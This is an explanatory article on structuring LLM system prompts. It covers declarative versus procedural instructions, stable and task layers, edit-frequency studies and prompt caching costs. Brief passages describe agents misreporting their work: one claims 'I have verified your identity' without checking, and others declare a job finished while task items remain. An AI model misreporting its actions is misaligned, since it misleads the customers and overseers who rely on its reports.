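# Declarative and procedural instructions in system prompts: separating role and tone from task logic

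## What do "declarative" and "procedural" mean in a prompt?

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before a conversation with a language model and that applies to every turn. A bank that wants a support assistant, for example, typically rents a model from a supplier rather than training its own. The bank then writes a few pages about who the assistant is, how it should sound, which problems it may settle alone and what it must do before it accesses an account. Customers usually don't see this text.

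Such prompts can be long and mix very different material. Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, worked with one version of the system prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The English text had 15,970 characters in 56 blocks, which covered topics such as the assistant's identity, security rules, and the workflow for committing code.

Many developers advise splitting a system prompt in two. The *stable layer* holds role, tone and lasting goals, which people seldom edit. The *task layer* holds task-specific rules and procedures, which people edit often or load only when a task needs them. A *layered prompt* is one that software assembles from separately stored layers like these. Developers who give this advice often call the stable layer "declarative" and the task layer "procedural". Both words are older than language models and have picked up several meanings.

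### What the model receives

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a chat, the developer's software sends a list of messages, each with content and a *message role*, a label that identifies where the text comes from. A template then turns the list into one sequence for the model to continue, with special tokens marking the boundaries between messages.

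Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* gives an example in which the system message asks for a friendly chatbot that always talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template puts the system message between a marker for the system role and an end marker, does the same for the user's question with a user marker, and then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there in pirate speech. Without that last marker, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it. The markers differ between models, even between two built from the same base model, and using the wrong ones makes the output drastically worse.

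So the model processes the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of tokens. Only the markers, and what the model learned about them in training, distinguish the bank's rules from the customer's complaint. Divisions within the system prompt work the same way, since a heading such as "Tone" is also made of tokens in that sequence.

Role names vary by supplier. In web.dev's *Prompt engineering*, a course module for people who build websites, the system prompt is written by the application developer and covers the model's role, tone, output format and global constraints. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, reserves the "system" role for messages that OpenAI itself adds and gives application developers a separate "developer" role. A bank that builds on OpenAI's models therefore sends what is usually called a system prompt as a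 developer message. The remaining roles are "user" for the customer's input, "assistant" for the model's replies, and "tool" for the output of programs the model can call, such as an account lookup. An assistant that works through a task by calling tools is commonly called an agent.

### What and how

A *declarative instruction* describes what should be true of the assistant or its result without saying how to achieve it, such as "Answers are short and courteous." A *procedural instruction* sets out steps, their order, or branches to follow, such as "Find the transaction, ask the customer what went wrong, then file the claim."

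Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, give a fuller list of what belongs on the procedural side, including sequences of actions, the breakdown of a task into subtasks, prerequisites, constraints on order, and the conditions under which a task is finished. They contrast this with factual knowledge, which covers what is true but not the order of operations. In one of their examples, from the game Minecraft, a model may know what a diamond pickaxe is and still plan an impossible step, such as smelting a diamond instead of mining the ore. The bank's assistant would make a similar mistake if it knew what a disputed payment is but filed the claim before finding the payment.

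A procedural instruction does not have to specify the order of every step. Leung and colleagues point out that prerequisites give only a partial order, since steps that do not depend on one another can come in any sequence. "Verify the customer's identity before you change anything on an account" requires only that verification come before any changes, while the three-step dispute procedure specifies the order of all its steps.

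The two kinds of instruction also require different evidence of *adherence*, the share of cases in which a model's output or action satisfies a given instruction. A reader can judge adherence to a rule about tone from the reply alone. Checking a rule about the order of steps requires the log of tool calls, because an assistant can write "I have verified your identity" without having done so.

The most declarative kind of prompt is the *outcome-first prompt*, which states the result, the success criteria and the limits, and leaves the steps to the model. "Declarative" and "procedural" describe how a rule is worded, and a rule can usually be worded either way. The identity check above is worded procedurally. "No account change ever happens for an unverified customer" forbids the same thing as a condition on the result, so the model has to work out that verification must come first.

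### Where the terms come from

Researchers in artificial intelligence had noticed the same thing by the 1970s, when they argued over how to put knowledge into a program. The blog post *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012) reproduces an example from the psychologists Dienes and Perner, in which a program should know that all humans are mortal. The declarative option is to store that general sentence. Whenever a new human enters the database, the program applies general rules of inference to the sentence and derives that this individual is mortal. The procedural option is a specialized routine that records each new human as mortal. Both options produce the same database entry, but the second program doesn't contain the general sentence, so it cannot use it for anything else, such as answering whether any human lives forever.

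Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, put formal logic and ordinary programs at opposite poles. In logic, every fact is valid whatever else the system contains, so people can add facts one at a time. But logic is slow because the machine has to search for the facts that matter, and the logic-based systems of the day could handle fewer than a hundred facts, often fewer than ten. A program spends no time deciding what to do next because the programmer has already decided, but a change to one subroutine can disrupt every other part that calls it. Winograd described programming languages that tried to combine some of the advantages of both. In one, a rule for putting block X on block Y is a list of steps (clear the top of Y, grasp X, move to Y, let go), while another rule is close to a logical statement: X is on Y if X is on some Z and Z is on Y.

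A year later, in a chapter on the "declarative/procedural controversy", Winograd defended the procedural side for cases like the toy blocks, writing that "many things we know are best seen as procedures". *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy*, a reading list at the University at Buffalo, opens with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's essay "Knowing How and Knowing That". The dispute in artificial intelligence faded without a winner, and every working system turned out to need some procedures.

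Kowalski (1979) expressed the idea as an equation in the title of his paper, "Algorithm = Logic + Control". The logic part specifies the knowledge about the problem, and the control part determines how the program uses that knowledge to solve it. Frühwirth and Abdennadher (2003), in a textbook chapter also titled *Algorithm = Logic + Control*, describe the two as "what" and "how". Kowalski cited databases as a parallel case, and they are still the easiest way to see the separation. A bank clerk who asks a database for all March payments over $500 describes the payments, and the database software determines which files to read and in what order.

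The analogy with prompts holds up to a point. A declarative instruction supplies logic and leaves control to the model, while a procedural one also supplies some of the control. But a database returns the payments that match the query and a subroutine runs its lines in order, whereas a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The model processes both kinds of instruction as text, and they only make some continuations more likely than others. People have to test whether one sentence in a prompt can change without disturbing the rest, as a fact in Winograd's logical systems could.

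### Four distinctions that travel together

People who call part of a prompt declarative may be drawing any of four contrasts. The word properly refers to the one described so far, what versus how.

Another distinction is stable versus changing, which concerns how often somebody edits the text. In web.dev's module, the system prompt is stable because it stays the same from one request to the next, while the user's input varies. The module's sample system prompt for a blog-writing assistant therefore puts the role, tone, task, number of titles to return and output format together in five lines. The advice to keep a stable layer and a task layer applies to a longer period, the weeks and months over which a company revises its policies. By that measure, those five lines might well belong in separate layers.

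An instruction's authority is a separate matter. An *instruction hierarchy* is a ranking of message roles that developers train a model to apply when instructions conflict. OpenAI calls its version the Chain of Command, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. In OpenAI's ranking, developer messages outrank user messages, and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them some. A sentence's rank therefore depends on which message it appears in. If the bank moves its dispute procedure from the developer message to a document that the assistant looks up with a search tool, the same words rank lower.

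The last contrast is grammatical, between a statement ("the limit is $500") and a command ("never settle more than $500"). It differs from the contrast between what and how, though the two are easy to confuse because recipes are usually written as commands and descriptions as statements. For example, "be courteous" is a command that gives no steps, while "lost-card reports go to the card team first and to the night desk after 8 p.m." is a statement that contains a sequence and a branch.

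### Eight instructions for a bank's assistant

The table sorts eight instructions for the bank's support assistant by all four contrasts. Seven are in the bank's system prompt. The eighth comes from a setting the customer saved in the bank's app, and the app adds it to each message the customer sends. The authority column uses OpenAI's names for the roles.

| Instruction | Wording | What or how | How often it changes | Authority | Grammar |
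|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are the support assistant of a retail bank." | What | Hardly ever | Developer | Statement |
| Tone | "Be plain and courteous." | What | Hardly ever | Developer | Command |
| Goal | "A conversation is over when the problem is solved or a colleague has taken it on." | What | Hardly ever | Developer | Statement |
| Dispute limit | "The largest dispute you may settle alone is $500." | What | Often | Developer | Statement |
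| Identity check | "Verify the customer's identity before you change anything on an account." | How | Hardly ever | Developer | Command |
| Dispute procedure | "Find the transaction, ask the customer what went wrong, then file the claim." | How | Often | Developer | Command |
| Lost cards | "Lost-card reports go to the card team first and to the night desk after 8 p.m." | How | Often | Developer | Statement |
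| Answer length | "Keep answers under 80 words." | What | With each customer | User | Command |

The contrasts don't always go together. Only three rows (the role, the goal and the dispute procedure) are either a stable statement about "what" or a changing command about "how". Authority doesn't help sort the bank's own text, because seven instructions share one rank.

The dispute limit and the identity check cause the most trouble in practice. The limit is purely declarative, a single number, but the bank may change it after any bad month for fraud. A developer who equates "declarative" with "stable" will put it next to the role description, in the part of the prompt that nobody is supposed to change. The identity check prescribes an order of actions, so it looks like task logic, but the bank will probably keep it indefinitely, and it applies to address changes and replacement cards as much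 as to disputes. The developer might put it with the dispute procedure in a *skill file*, a text file of task instructions that an agent reads in full only when the task calls for it, or that software appends to its prompt. If the agent opens that file only for disputes, it won't have the identity check in its prompt when a customer calls to change an address.

The identity check can also be enforced in code, so that it doesn't depend on the prompt's wording. A *tool-level check* is code that blocks a tool call unless a stated condition holds. With one in place, the account-change tool does not run for an unverified customer.

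### Other uses of "declarative"

Research papers do not keep to one meaning either, so it is worth looking at the actual prompts before comparing results.

Some authors call an instruction declarative when it states the desired outcome. *Prompt Decorators* (Kalami Heris, 2025) proposes short tags that a user puts above a request to set the tone, format or style of reasoning. It calls these tags declarative because they specify what to achieve and not how to act, but a few paragraphs later it says they specify "how" to think or respond, as opposed to "what" to discuss. Both descriptions make sense, since a formal tone is part of the desired answer and also part of how the answer treats its topic. However, one tag is an instruction to carry out the task in labeled steps, which is procedural on any ordinary reading.

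Mason uses "declarative" as a grammatical term, so "NEVER do X" is imperative and "X: disabled" is declarative. In one rewrite, a Spanish instruction to use certain tools very frequently becomes an entry that lists their frequency of use as very high. The rewrite changes neither the demand on the model nor the number of steps. Mason also calls the original wording "procedural" in one experiment and "imperative" in another, so a reader could easily mistake a finding about phrasing for one about goals and steps.

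A third usage contrasts text with code. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin et al., 2026) calls a bank-support agent declarative because it reads skill files in plain language. The "imperative" agent in the comparison follows a state machine, a program that fixes which phase of the work comes next. This usage is close to that of the 1970s, when declarative knowledge meant whatever a system stored as sentences and consulted. By that standard, everything in a system prompt is declarative, including the dispute procedure. But the skill files contain preconditions and constraints on order, so they are largely procedural if the test is what versus how.

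## Why keep role and tone apart from task logic?

Developers who recommend the split give some mix of four reasons. The parts of a prompt change at different rates, so a team can leave the settled text alone while it revises the rest. Different people are responsible for different parts. An edit to one part should not alter the behavior that another part controls. And a part that stands by itself can have its own tests and serve in several prompts. (A split can also lower caching costs, depending on how software assembles the prompt.)

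All four depend on claims about prompts or their writers that may be false. Researchers have data on some of these claims and almost none on others.

### The case from practice

A 2026 post on the software blog tianpan.co argues for this separation, opening with a story about a financial technology startup. A safety reviewer added four lines to the system prompt so that the assistant would refuse to give tax advice for a country where the company had no license. Within days, the score on a customer onboarding test had dropped 7 points, although onboarding had nothing to do with tax. The model had started to hedge on every question that mentioned a country, including which currency an account held. The product team removed the rule. The safety team reworded it and put it back, and a similar fault appeared three weeks later.

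According to the post, the problem was that the prompt mixed three concerns in a single text of 2,400 tokens, not how it was worded. The assistant's voice belongs to product staff and changes only when the brand does, which is rare. Output format belongs to the engineers who maintain the software that displays the replies. Policy, which covers refusals, escalation and matters such as a ban on naming competitors, belongs to legal and compliance staff and changes often, sometimes urgently after one bad incident. The post recommends a prose file for the voice, a schema that software enforces for the format, and a table of policy records, each with a trigger and a treatment.

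At the bank, the brand team could then reword "Be plain and courteous" without revisiting the dispute limit, and the fraud team could lower the limit without asking the brand team. This sounds sensible, but the post offers no data beyond the story. Its estimate that a mature prompt is 60% policy, 25% voice and 15% format is a guess based on experience.

*SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system for personal agents that keeps the agent's role, style and lasting constraints in one file, takes project conventions and local instructions from the folder where the agent is working, and stores accumulated memory in a third place. According to the paper, if an agent's identity is mixed with its accumulated knowledge, its behavior will shift unpredictably as that knowledge grows.

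Kalami Heris argues for a similar separation in the requests users type. When users put the instruction on how to answer into the question itself, they can't easily reuse it or check which instructions are active. If they put it in a short tag above the request, they can reuse it unchanged. The idea comes from Python decorators, which add steps to a function, such as writing a log entry, without changing the function itself. Similarly, a tone tag should change vocabulary, phrasing and rhythm but not the facts.

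The analogy is limited because a wrapped Python function still runs the same code, whereas a model has no separate inner task that the tag leaves unchanged. Kalami Heris used worked scenarios instead of benchmarks, and warns that tags can interfere with one another. For example, formatting may cut the reasoning short, and a refinement pass may override the tone.

### How often each part changes

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct evidence on rates of change. The researchers started with an existing collection of 61,448 prompts from Python projects on GitHub. They removed prompts that were empty, not in English or shorter than 15 words, and kept only repositories with at least 50 stars, ten contributors and six months of activity. They then followed each file's version history up to August 1, 2024, and found 1,262 changed prompts in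 243 repositories.

Two of the researchers labeled the changes by hand. On a trial sample of 65, their labels overlapped by 65% on average, which they considered acceptable for a scheme with so many categories. Many prompts had changed in more than one way, so the total came to 1,463 edits. Of these, 942 added, removed or altered the meaning of a particular component. The table breaks down those 942 by component, with an example of each from the bank's prompt.

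| Component | Example | Edits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consideration (instructions and constraints for doing the task) | "The largest dispute you may settle alone is $500." | 569 | 60.40% |
| Additional information | A list of the bank's current cards | 154 | 16.35% |
| Output instruction (format, length, style) | "Be plain and courteous." | 112 | 11.89% |
| Example | A sample reply to a lost-card report | 75 | 7.96% |
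| Role | "You are the support assistant of a retail bank." | 30 | 3.18% |
| Directive (the core task) | "Help the customer with the problem they describe." | 2 | 0.21% |

Developers edited considerations 19 times as often as roles, which fits the argument for the split, but they edited the core task least of all. Dividing these prompts purely by how often developers edit them would put the role and the core task together and the constraints somewhere else. That division agrees with the advice to keep lasting goals in the stable layer, but not with the common shorthand of "role in one file, task in the other".

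There is no separate figure for tone. Tafreshipour and colleagues had planned separate categories for style and output format, but merged them because the two overlapped so often in real prompts. Tone edits are counted among the 112 edits to output instructions.

The percentages are also shares of all edits, so they don't measure how likely developers were to edit a given sentence. A role usually takes one sentence, while a prompt may contain dozens of constraints, so edits to the role would be a small share even if developers were equally likely to edit any sentence. Tafreshipour and colleagues don't report how many of the prompts had a role. Their 15-word minimum removed short texts such as "You are a helpful assistant." It probably removed pieces of layered prompts too, because developers often store the parts of a prompt separately in their code and join them when the program runs.

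Roles might also stay the same because nobody thinks they are worth changing. Desmond and Brachman (2024), in *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, examined 1,523 edits from 57 sessions in which IBM staff worked on prompts in 2023. The staff rarely edited the persona. When they did, 18% of the edits undid or redid an earlier one, compared with 8–9% for the task instructions and the context (examples, documents and input queries). Desmond and Brachman suggest that people may have found these edits had little effect or unexpected effects. It would take experiments to show whether personas change results, but if people leave the persona alone because they don't care about it, they have little reason to build a separate layer for it.

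### Newer prompts and instruction files

Most of the prompts Tafreshipour and colleagues studied handled a single task, such as writing a database query. Coding agents now work from much longer standing instructions, and several newer studies track how those instructions change.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) ran 1,886 releases of five coding agents, including Claude Code, and captured the first request each release sent to its model. Statements of the agent's identity took up a median of 0.6% to 2.3% of the instruction text, depending on the agent. Guidance on communication, meaning what the user reads and in which form, took up 21% to 40%. So the text nearest to "tone" was among the largest parts of these prompts.

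Guidance on tone and style also changed between releases. In Google's Gemini CLI, communication guidance had a median share of 21.2% over all releases but only 6.5% in the latest one, although a share can also fall because other text has grown. Claude Code's policy on comments in code changed five times, from a ban unless the user asks for them to an instruction to match the density of existing comments. Paixão and colleagues don't report edit rates for each type of text, so their data don't show whether tone changes more slowly than task rules. They did find that changes come in bursts. Only 29% of the steps between releases altered any instruction or tool, and for each agent, between five and ten steps accounted for half of all the characters edited.

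Developers who use coding agents also write instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, for the agent to consult as it works. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, counted 5,396 additions and deletions of headings in 448 of these files. Commands for building and running the software accounted for 22% of the changes, and lists of dos and don'ts for another 15%. Both are task text, so the pattern resembles the older one. But none of the 16 categories used covers role or tone. An earlier study, *Agent READMEs* (2025), derived those categories from the files themselves, so developers probably write little about role or tone there.

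Many of these files hardly change, and for those it makes little difference which half is more stable. In Shanto and colleagues' sample, the typical file had two recorded edits. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that of 155 AGENTS.md files, half had never changed and another 23% had changed once. *Agent READMEs* found more activity, with 59% to 67% of files changing in more than one commit (a saved set of changes).

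### Who edits what

The ownership argument holds only when a prompt has several owners. In the files that Shanto and colleagues studied, the median number of authors was one, and the most active author made 88% to 96% of the edits on average, depending on the file format. A developer working alone gains nothing from separating the brand team's text from the compliance team's.

Practitioners describe system prompts at companies as the work of several people. Microsoft's *System prompt engineering*, a page of design guidance, calls the system prompt a shared artifact that designers refine with product managers, engineers and applied scientists. Nobody seems to have measured how often people on such teams interfere with one another's work.

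There is better evidence that people lose track of who changed what. Tafreshipour and colleagues looked at 931 commit messages for prompt changes, and only 204 mentioned the prompt at all. Of those, 142 said something like "Update prompts". If the bank kept its dispute rules in a separate file, the version history would at least show that someone had changed them, whatever the message said.

### Does an edit stay where it was made?

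Keeping tone and task rules in separate files prevents anyone from rewriting the tone by accident while editing a dispute rule. The edit may still change the assistant's tone, because the model processes the joined text as one sequence. The tianpan.co post acknowledges this. The easiest step it proposes is to split the prompt into three files that a script joins again, so the model receives the same string as before.

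The post expects a more demanding step to limit the tax rule's effects. A classifier sorts each incoming request by topic, and software inserts only the policies that match. The tax rule couldn't affect onboarding conversations because it would be absent from them. The protection comes from leaving text out, so a classifier that misreads a request can also leave out a rule the request needed.

Edits can also introduce contradictions into a prompt. Tafreshipour and colleagues used a language model to flag possible cases. Two of the researchers reviewed the 205 candidates and confirmed 15. In one case, a prompt included an instruction to write code in chunks of 400 lines. A developer changed the number to 150 but left an instruction in the last line to provide the next 400 lines.

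Fifteen cases among 1,262 changed prompts is not many. The count includes only conflicts visible in the text, so it would leave out problems like the startup's tax rule, which didn't contradict anything. Separating role from task also wouldn't have prevented the error in the example, since both numbers belong to the task. Eight of the 15 cases were conflicts between two considerations, which the separation would usually leave in the same layer.

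Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of contained edits more directly in *Local Edits, Global Ripples*. Their agent, built at Amazon, writes workflows that other software runs. They divided its prompt into seven segments, including planning, tool use, validation and final output, and allowed each correction to add text to only one segment. An edit to the tool-use segment still changed how the agent looked up resources and whether its workflows passed validation. Another edit helped when tested alone but did harm when combined with earlier edits. They concluded that "edit locality does not imply effect locality". None of the seven segments was a role or a tone, so the finding concerns boundaries within task text, but it still counts against the general idea that a heading contains the effects of the text below it.

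*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) bears more directly on tone. In the study, small open models revised their own instructions after a mistake. When the original instructions were sound, revisions aimed at the mistake lowered the overall score, mostly because they rewrote the line that set the length and format of responses. Many developers would treat that line as presentation and expect changing it to be harmless. Confining edits to one place helped in some settings but not in others.

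For the same reason, the low number of role edits in Tafreshipour and colleagues' data can't show that roles are independent of tasks. A role description that is rarely edited may still affect every answer.

### Separate tests and reuse

If an edit to one part of a prompt can affect other parts, separate tests for each part are less useful than they seem. The tianpan.co post proposes one set of tests for voice, one for format and one for policy, under which a change to an independent policy file would need only the policy tests. But in the post's example, a test of onboarding caught the fault, and a narrow check that the assistant refused to give tax advice might well have passed. Separate tests help people find the cause of a failure, but they can't replace a test of the assembled prompt, so Mao and colleagues tested each new edit on top of all the edits they had already accepted.

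There is stronger evidence that a general system prompt can be reused across tasks. *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a method that tunes one system prompt over many tasks. The resulting prompt worked well on 14 data sets not used in the tuning, and new tasks then needed fewer rounds of adjustment. However, the method updates the task prompts at the same time, so that the two fit each other. *P3* (2025) also tunes the system prompt jointly with the text added to each user's request, although the system prompt stays fixed in use. Neither method combines parts that were written independently. "General" here also means useful across tasks, which is different from describing a role or tone.

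For task logic, Microsoft's *Define task behavior patterns* recommends standalone units that people can reuse across prompts without rewriting them. Each unit has a trigger, ordered steps, a required output and instructions for handling failure. The bank's dispute procedure would fit this form easily.

### Voice as part of everything else

Microsoft's *Content engineering* describes personality, voice and tone as "embedded" in the system prompt, because the wording of the role, task and rules directly shapes how the assistant sounds. This contradicts an assumption behind all of the arguments above, that tone is an identifiable part of the prompt.

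The guidance's own examples show that one instruction can set both tone and task. One role description calls a meeting assistant a "teammate", which defines both its job and its manner. A task instruction asks for three bullet points of fewer than 15 words each, so the output won't sound leisurely whatever the tone file contains. Another rule allows the word "sorry" only when the system has made a mistake, which affects tone but is also a policy on admitting fault. If the bank moved all such sentences into a tone file, the task layer would lose some of its rules, but if it left them in place, the task layer would still affect tone.

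Voice also depends on what an assistant is for. Microsoft wants agents that work alongside people to be warm and speak in the first person, while agents that only carry out a task should avoid the first person. A company with both kinds of agent can't use one voice file for all of them.

Tone can also affect what a reply says is true. In Microsoft's *Define system-level behavior*, an assistant has to report that two action items are unresolved. The page gives "All set, you're good to go" as an example of what not to write, since it is friendlier but false. The right tone therefore depends on how the task has gone.

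Kalami Heris's paper contains a similar case, apparently by accident, in an example that combines tags for candor, professional tone and repeated refinement to write feedback for an employee who misses deadlines. The first version tells the employee that the delays have affected the team's delivery. The last version leaves this out and says that more consistency with deadlines will strengthen the employee's "leadership potential", although the tags were meant to change only the manner of the message.

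Even files written to hold a persona can contain task logic. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces the default text of SOUL.md, a file that defines an agent's persona, tone and boundaries. The file's guidance on being resourceful includes an ordered procedure for the agent to follow before asking for help: "Read the file. Check the context. Search for it."

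These examples show that no way of dividing a prompt will put all the tone in one part, but Microsoft still recommends dividing it. *Content engineering* tells designers to separate role, task, rules and examples because the result is easier to test and revise, and it lists explicit voice rules, such as using contractions. *Define system-level behavior* treats persona, voice and tone as one item, written once and applied to every response, and leaves the task workflow to define what information a task requires. Microsoft's *Define tone and context behavior* adds a rule of thumb: behavior that should always hold goes with the system-level rules, and behavior that varies by situation goes with the guidance for those situations.

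Under that rule, the bank would keep "Be plain and courteous" in the stable layer and put advice on speaking to a customer who has just lost money to fraud with the fraud procedure. The brand team would then have to read the fraud procedure as well as its own file, because both affect how the bank sounds.

Instructions on one subject can also become inconsistent when they are kept in two places. Many projects keep separate instruction files for different coding agents, and Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections that covered the same topic in two such files. In 16% of the pairs, an agent would behave differently depending on which file it read. One project's AGENTS.md required Prettier for checking code formatting, while its CLAUDE.md required a rival tool, Biome. Some of the differences may be deliberate, since half of the pairs applied to different parts of a project. But the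 files often used different headings for the same topic, so a developer who updated one section had no obvious sign that another needed the same change.

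## How is a layered prompt put together?

The assistant's software assembles a layered prompt at run time. It starts with the fixed text on identity, adds definitions of the tools the model can call, selects the rules that apply in the current setting, and adds facts about the session, such as the time or the working folder. It then puts the user's request at the end. The agent usually loads skill files later, opening them during the conversation.

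### OPENDEV, a documented case

Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes this process for OPENDEV, an open-source programming assistant that runs on the command line, and prints its prompt templates. The main instructions are in 21 separate files, called sections. Every section has a priority number, and some also have a condition. When the agent starts, a component called the PromptComposer builds the system prompt in four steps:

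1. **Filter.** It checks each condition against the current setting and drops the sections that fail, without reading their files.
2. **Sort.** It puts the remaining sections in order of priority, lowest number first.
3. **Load.** It reads the files and replaces placeholders with the current names of tools. A developer who renames the editing tool changes one entry in a registry and leaves the files alone.
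4. **Join.** It connects the sections and adds them to a short text about the agent's role and a block of facts about the environment.

Suppose someone starts OPENDEV with a Claude model in a folder that the version-control program Git tracks. The prompt includes the section on Git, which applies only in Git repositories, and omits the notes on OpenAI's models and on the hosting company Fireworks. Only one supplier's notes can apply at a time, so no prompt contains more than 19 of the 21 sections.

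| Priority | What the sections cover | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| 10–30 | Security policy, tone and style, a ban on time estimates | Be direct and leave out preambles |
| 40–50 | How to work through a turn, which tool to choose | Say what you will do, then call the tool in the same response |
| 55–65 | Code quality, risky actions, error recovery, delegation | Read a file before you edit it |
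| 70–80 | Git, task lists, notes for the model's supplier (all conditional) | Check the status and the changes, then draft the commit message |
| 85–95 | Shortened tool output, scratch files, references to code | Give the file and line number |

"Priority" here means position only. A section numbered 10 appears before one numbered 80 but doesn't override it.

Bui also sorts the sections by topic into five tiers: core identity, tool definitions, safety and rules, provider-specific guidance, and dynamic context. Procedural text appears in most of them. Even the role text specifies which jobs the agent should do itself and which it should delegate to a subagent, a helper agent with its own instructions and tools. The tone file includes a rule against creating files unless absolutely necessary. The rule to read a file before editing it prescribes an order of actions, as the bank's identity check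 does. OPENDEV keeps that rule with the general rules on safe work instead of in a file for one task.

OPENDEV sends full tool definitions separately from the system prompt. To keep the request short, it leaves out the definitions of external tools until the agent has searched for them. It handles skill files similarly. The agent opens them with a tool, and the software looks for them among OPENDEV's bundled files, the user's own files and the project's files. In an optional thinking phase, a model plans without access to tools. The prompt for this phase has only four sections, because Bui wanted to avoid pushing the model to act too soon.

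Before each call to the model, OPENDEV assembles the full list of messages from six sources in a fixed order:

1. the system prompt, with notes on what worked earlier in the project
2. lasting rules set by the project or the user
3. files and images the user has attached
4. the conversation so far
5. reminders
6. the user's current request

The reminders repeat rules that the model has already received. According to Bui, agents in sessions of more than 15 tool calls regularly stopped following parts of the system prompt. An agent told to run tests after every edit, for example, would do so for a while and then stop. OPENDEV therefore checks for eight situations, such as an agent declaring a job finished while items remain on its task list, and inserts a short user message just before the next model call. Bui reports "noticeably higher compliance" with user messages than with system messages,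 but gives no figures.

Session data can contain instructions as well as facts. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes another coding agent, whose software adds the working folder and the agent's own process number to the system prompt when a session starts, along with an instruction never to kill that process. The same block instructs the agent to stop at a certain step and write a chronological summary so that a fresh session can continue the work. This last instruction is procedural, with the step number filled in at run time.

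OPENDEV shows how a developer can build a layered prompt. Bui argues that irrelevant sections waste space and dilute the relevant ones, but acknowledges that the paper lacks a systematic quantitative evaluation, so it doesn't show how much the layers help.

### Places for a task rule

A developer can put the same rule in several places, and the choice determines when the model receives it.

| Place | When the model receives it | Example from the bank | Main drawback |
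|---|---|---|---|
| System or developer message | With every request | The identity check | Takes up space in conversations it doesn't concern |
| User turn | With one customer's message | "Keep answers under 80 words." | Ranks below a developer message |
| Tool description | Whenever the software offers the tool | "Use this tool to file a claim once you have found the transaction." | Covers only that tool |
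| Skill file | After the agent opens it | The dispute procedure | The agent may fail to open it |

Anthropic and OpenAI have given conflicting advice on the first two. In November 2025, Anthropic's guide to role prompting told developers to set the role in the system prompt and "put everything else, like task-specific instructions, in the user turn instead." In July 2026, OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide compared the developer message to a function in a program and the user message to the function's arguments. Under OpenAI's approach, the developer message contained the rules and business logic, and the user message supplied only the input. The guide suggested a usual order for the developer message: identity, instructions, examples, then context that may differ between requests.

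The conflict arises partly because "task" can mean a single job or a standing procedure. The examples in Anthropic's guide are single jobs, such as reviewing one software contract, where the person who makes the request also writes the instructions. The bank's dispute procedure is a standing rule for thousands of conversations in which customers write the user turn. To follow the advice literally, the bank's software would have to add the procedure to each customer's message. Under OpenAI's ranking, the procedure would then have no more authority than the customer's own words.

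In Anthropic's more recent documentation, the system prompt holds more than the role. *Prompt caching* (December 2026 version) tells developers to put tool definitions, system instructions, context and examples at the start of a prompt.

Google's advice on what to put in the system prompt depends on the product. In web.dev's blog-title example, the task never varies, so everything except the post goes in the system prompt. If users later want more control, the developer can move a component such as style into the user prompt and offer it as a drop-down menu. In an open-ended writing assistant, users specify most of the task themselves. Google's guide to prompting Gemini lists persona and tone separately from the goal and the task.

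*What should go in the system prompt vs. the user prompt?* (hamel.dev, 2025), a page on Hamel Husain's site about evaluating language models, recommends trying both placements and measuring the results, because models differ in how they handle the two and may change between versions. As a starting point, it suggests putting the role and static rules in the system prompt, and task details and examples in the user prompt. web.dev and OpenAI instead put examples with the standing instructions. In unclear cases, Husain's page favors the user prompt, which is easier to debug and to move between models. For a bank, I expect the question of authority to matter more than portability.

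OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 puts most rules about a single tool in that tool's description: when to use it, what input it needs, what side effects it has, whether a retry is safe and which errors are common. System instructions are for rules that apply across tools. By that standard, the bank's identity check belongs in the developer message, and a warning that filing a claim twice creates two claims belongs in the claims tool's description. The guidance also recommends a short personality block and fewer process instructions.

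OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide now tells developers to keep prompts in their application's code, where changes go through the same review and tests as other code changes. OpenAI used to store reusable prompts for developers on its own platform, but it scheduled that service to close on November 30, 2026.

### Why stable text goes first

The order of the parts affects the price. A model computes intermediate results for each token in a prompt, and these depend on all the tokens before it. With *prompt caching*, a supplier stores the results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later request begins with the same text. OpenAI explains that the whole prefix must match. The model has to process everything again from the first token that differs, even if the rest of the text is identical.

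Suppose a prompt has 5,000 stable tokens and 1,000 that change with each request, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. If the stable text comes first, a request costs as much as 5,000 × 0.1 + 1,000 = 1,500 tokens at the normal price. If the changing text comes first, nothing after it can match the cache, so the request costs the full 6,000.

Many current models have larger discounts than that. The table repeats the calculation at the prices Anthropic and OpenAI listed in late 2026, and at the 50% discount in *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024), which announced OpenAI's first caching feature.

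| Price of a cached token | Where it applies | Stable text first | Changing text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | OpenAI at launch, October 2024 | 3,500 | 6,000 |
| 10% | Claude Haiku 5.5; most OpenAI models since GPT-5.6 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| 5% | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5; GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 1,250 | 6,000 |
| 2.5% | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,125 | 6,000 |

These sums leave out the charge for storing the results. Both companies charge 1.25 times the normal price for the shortest storage period, which is five minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI. The first request therefore costs 5,000 × 1.25 + 1,000 = 7,250, compared with 6,000 without caching. At the 10% rate, ten requests within the storage period cost 7,250 + 9 × 1,500 = 20,750, compared with 60,000 without caching.

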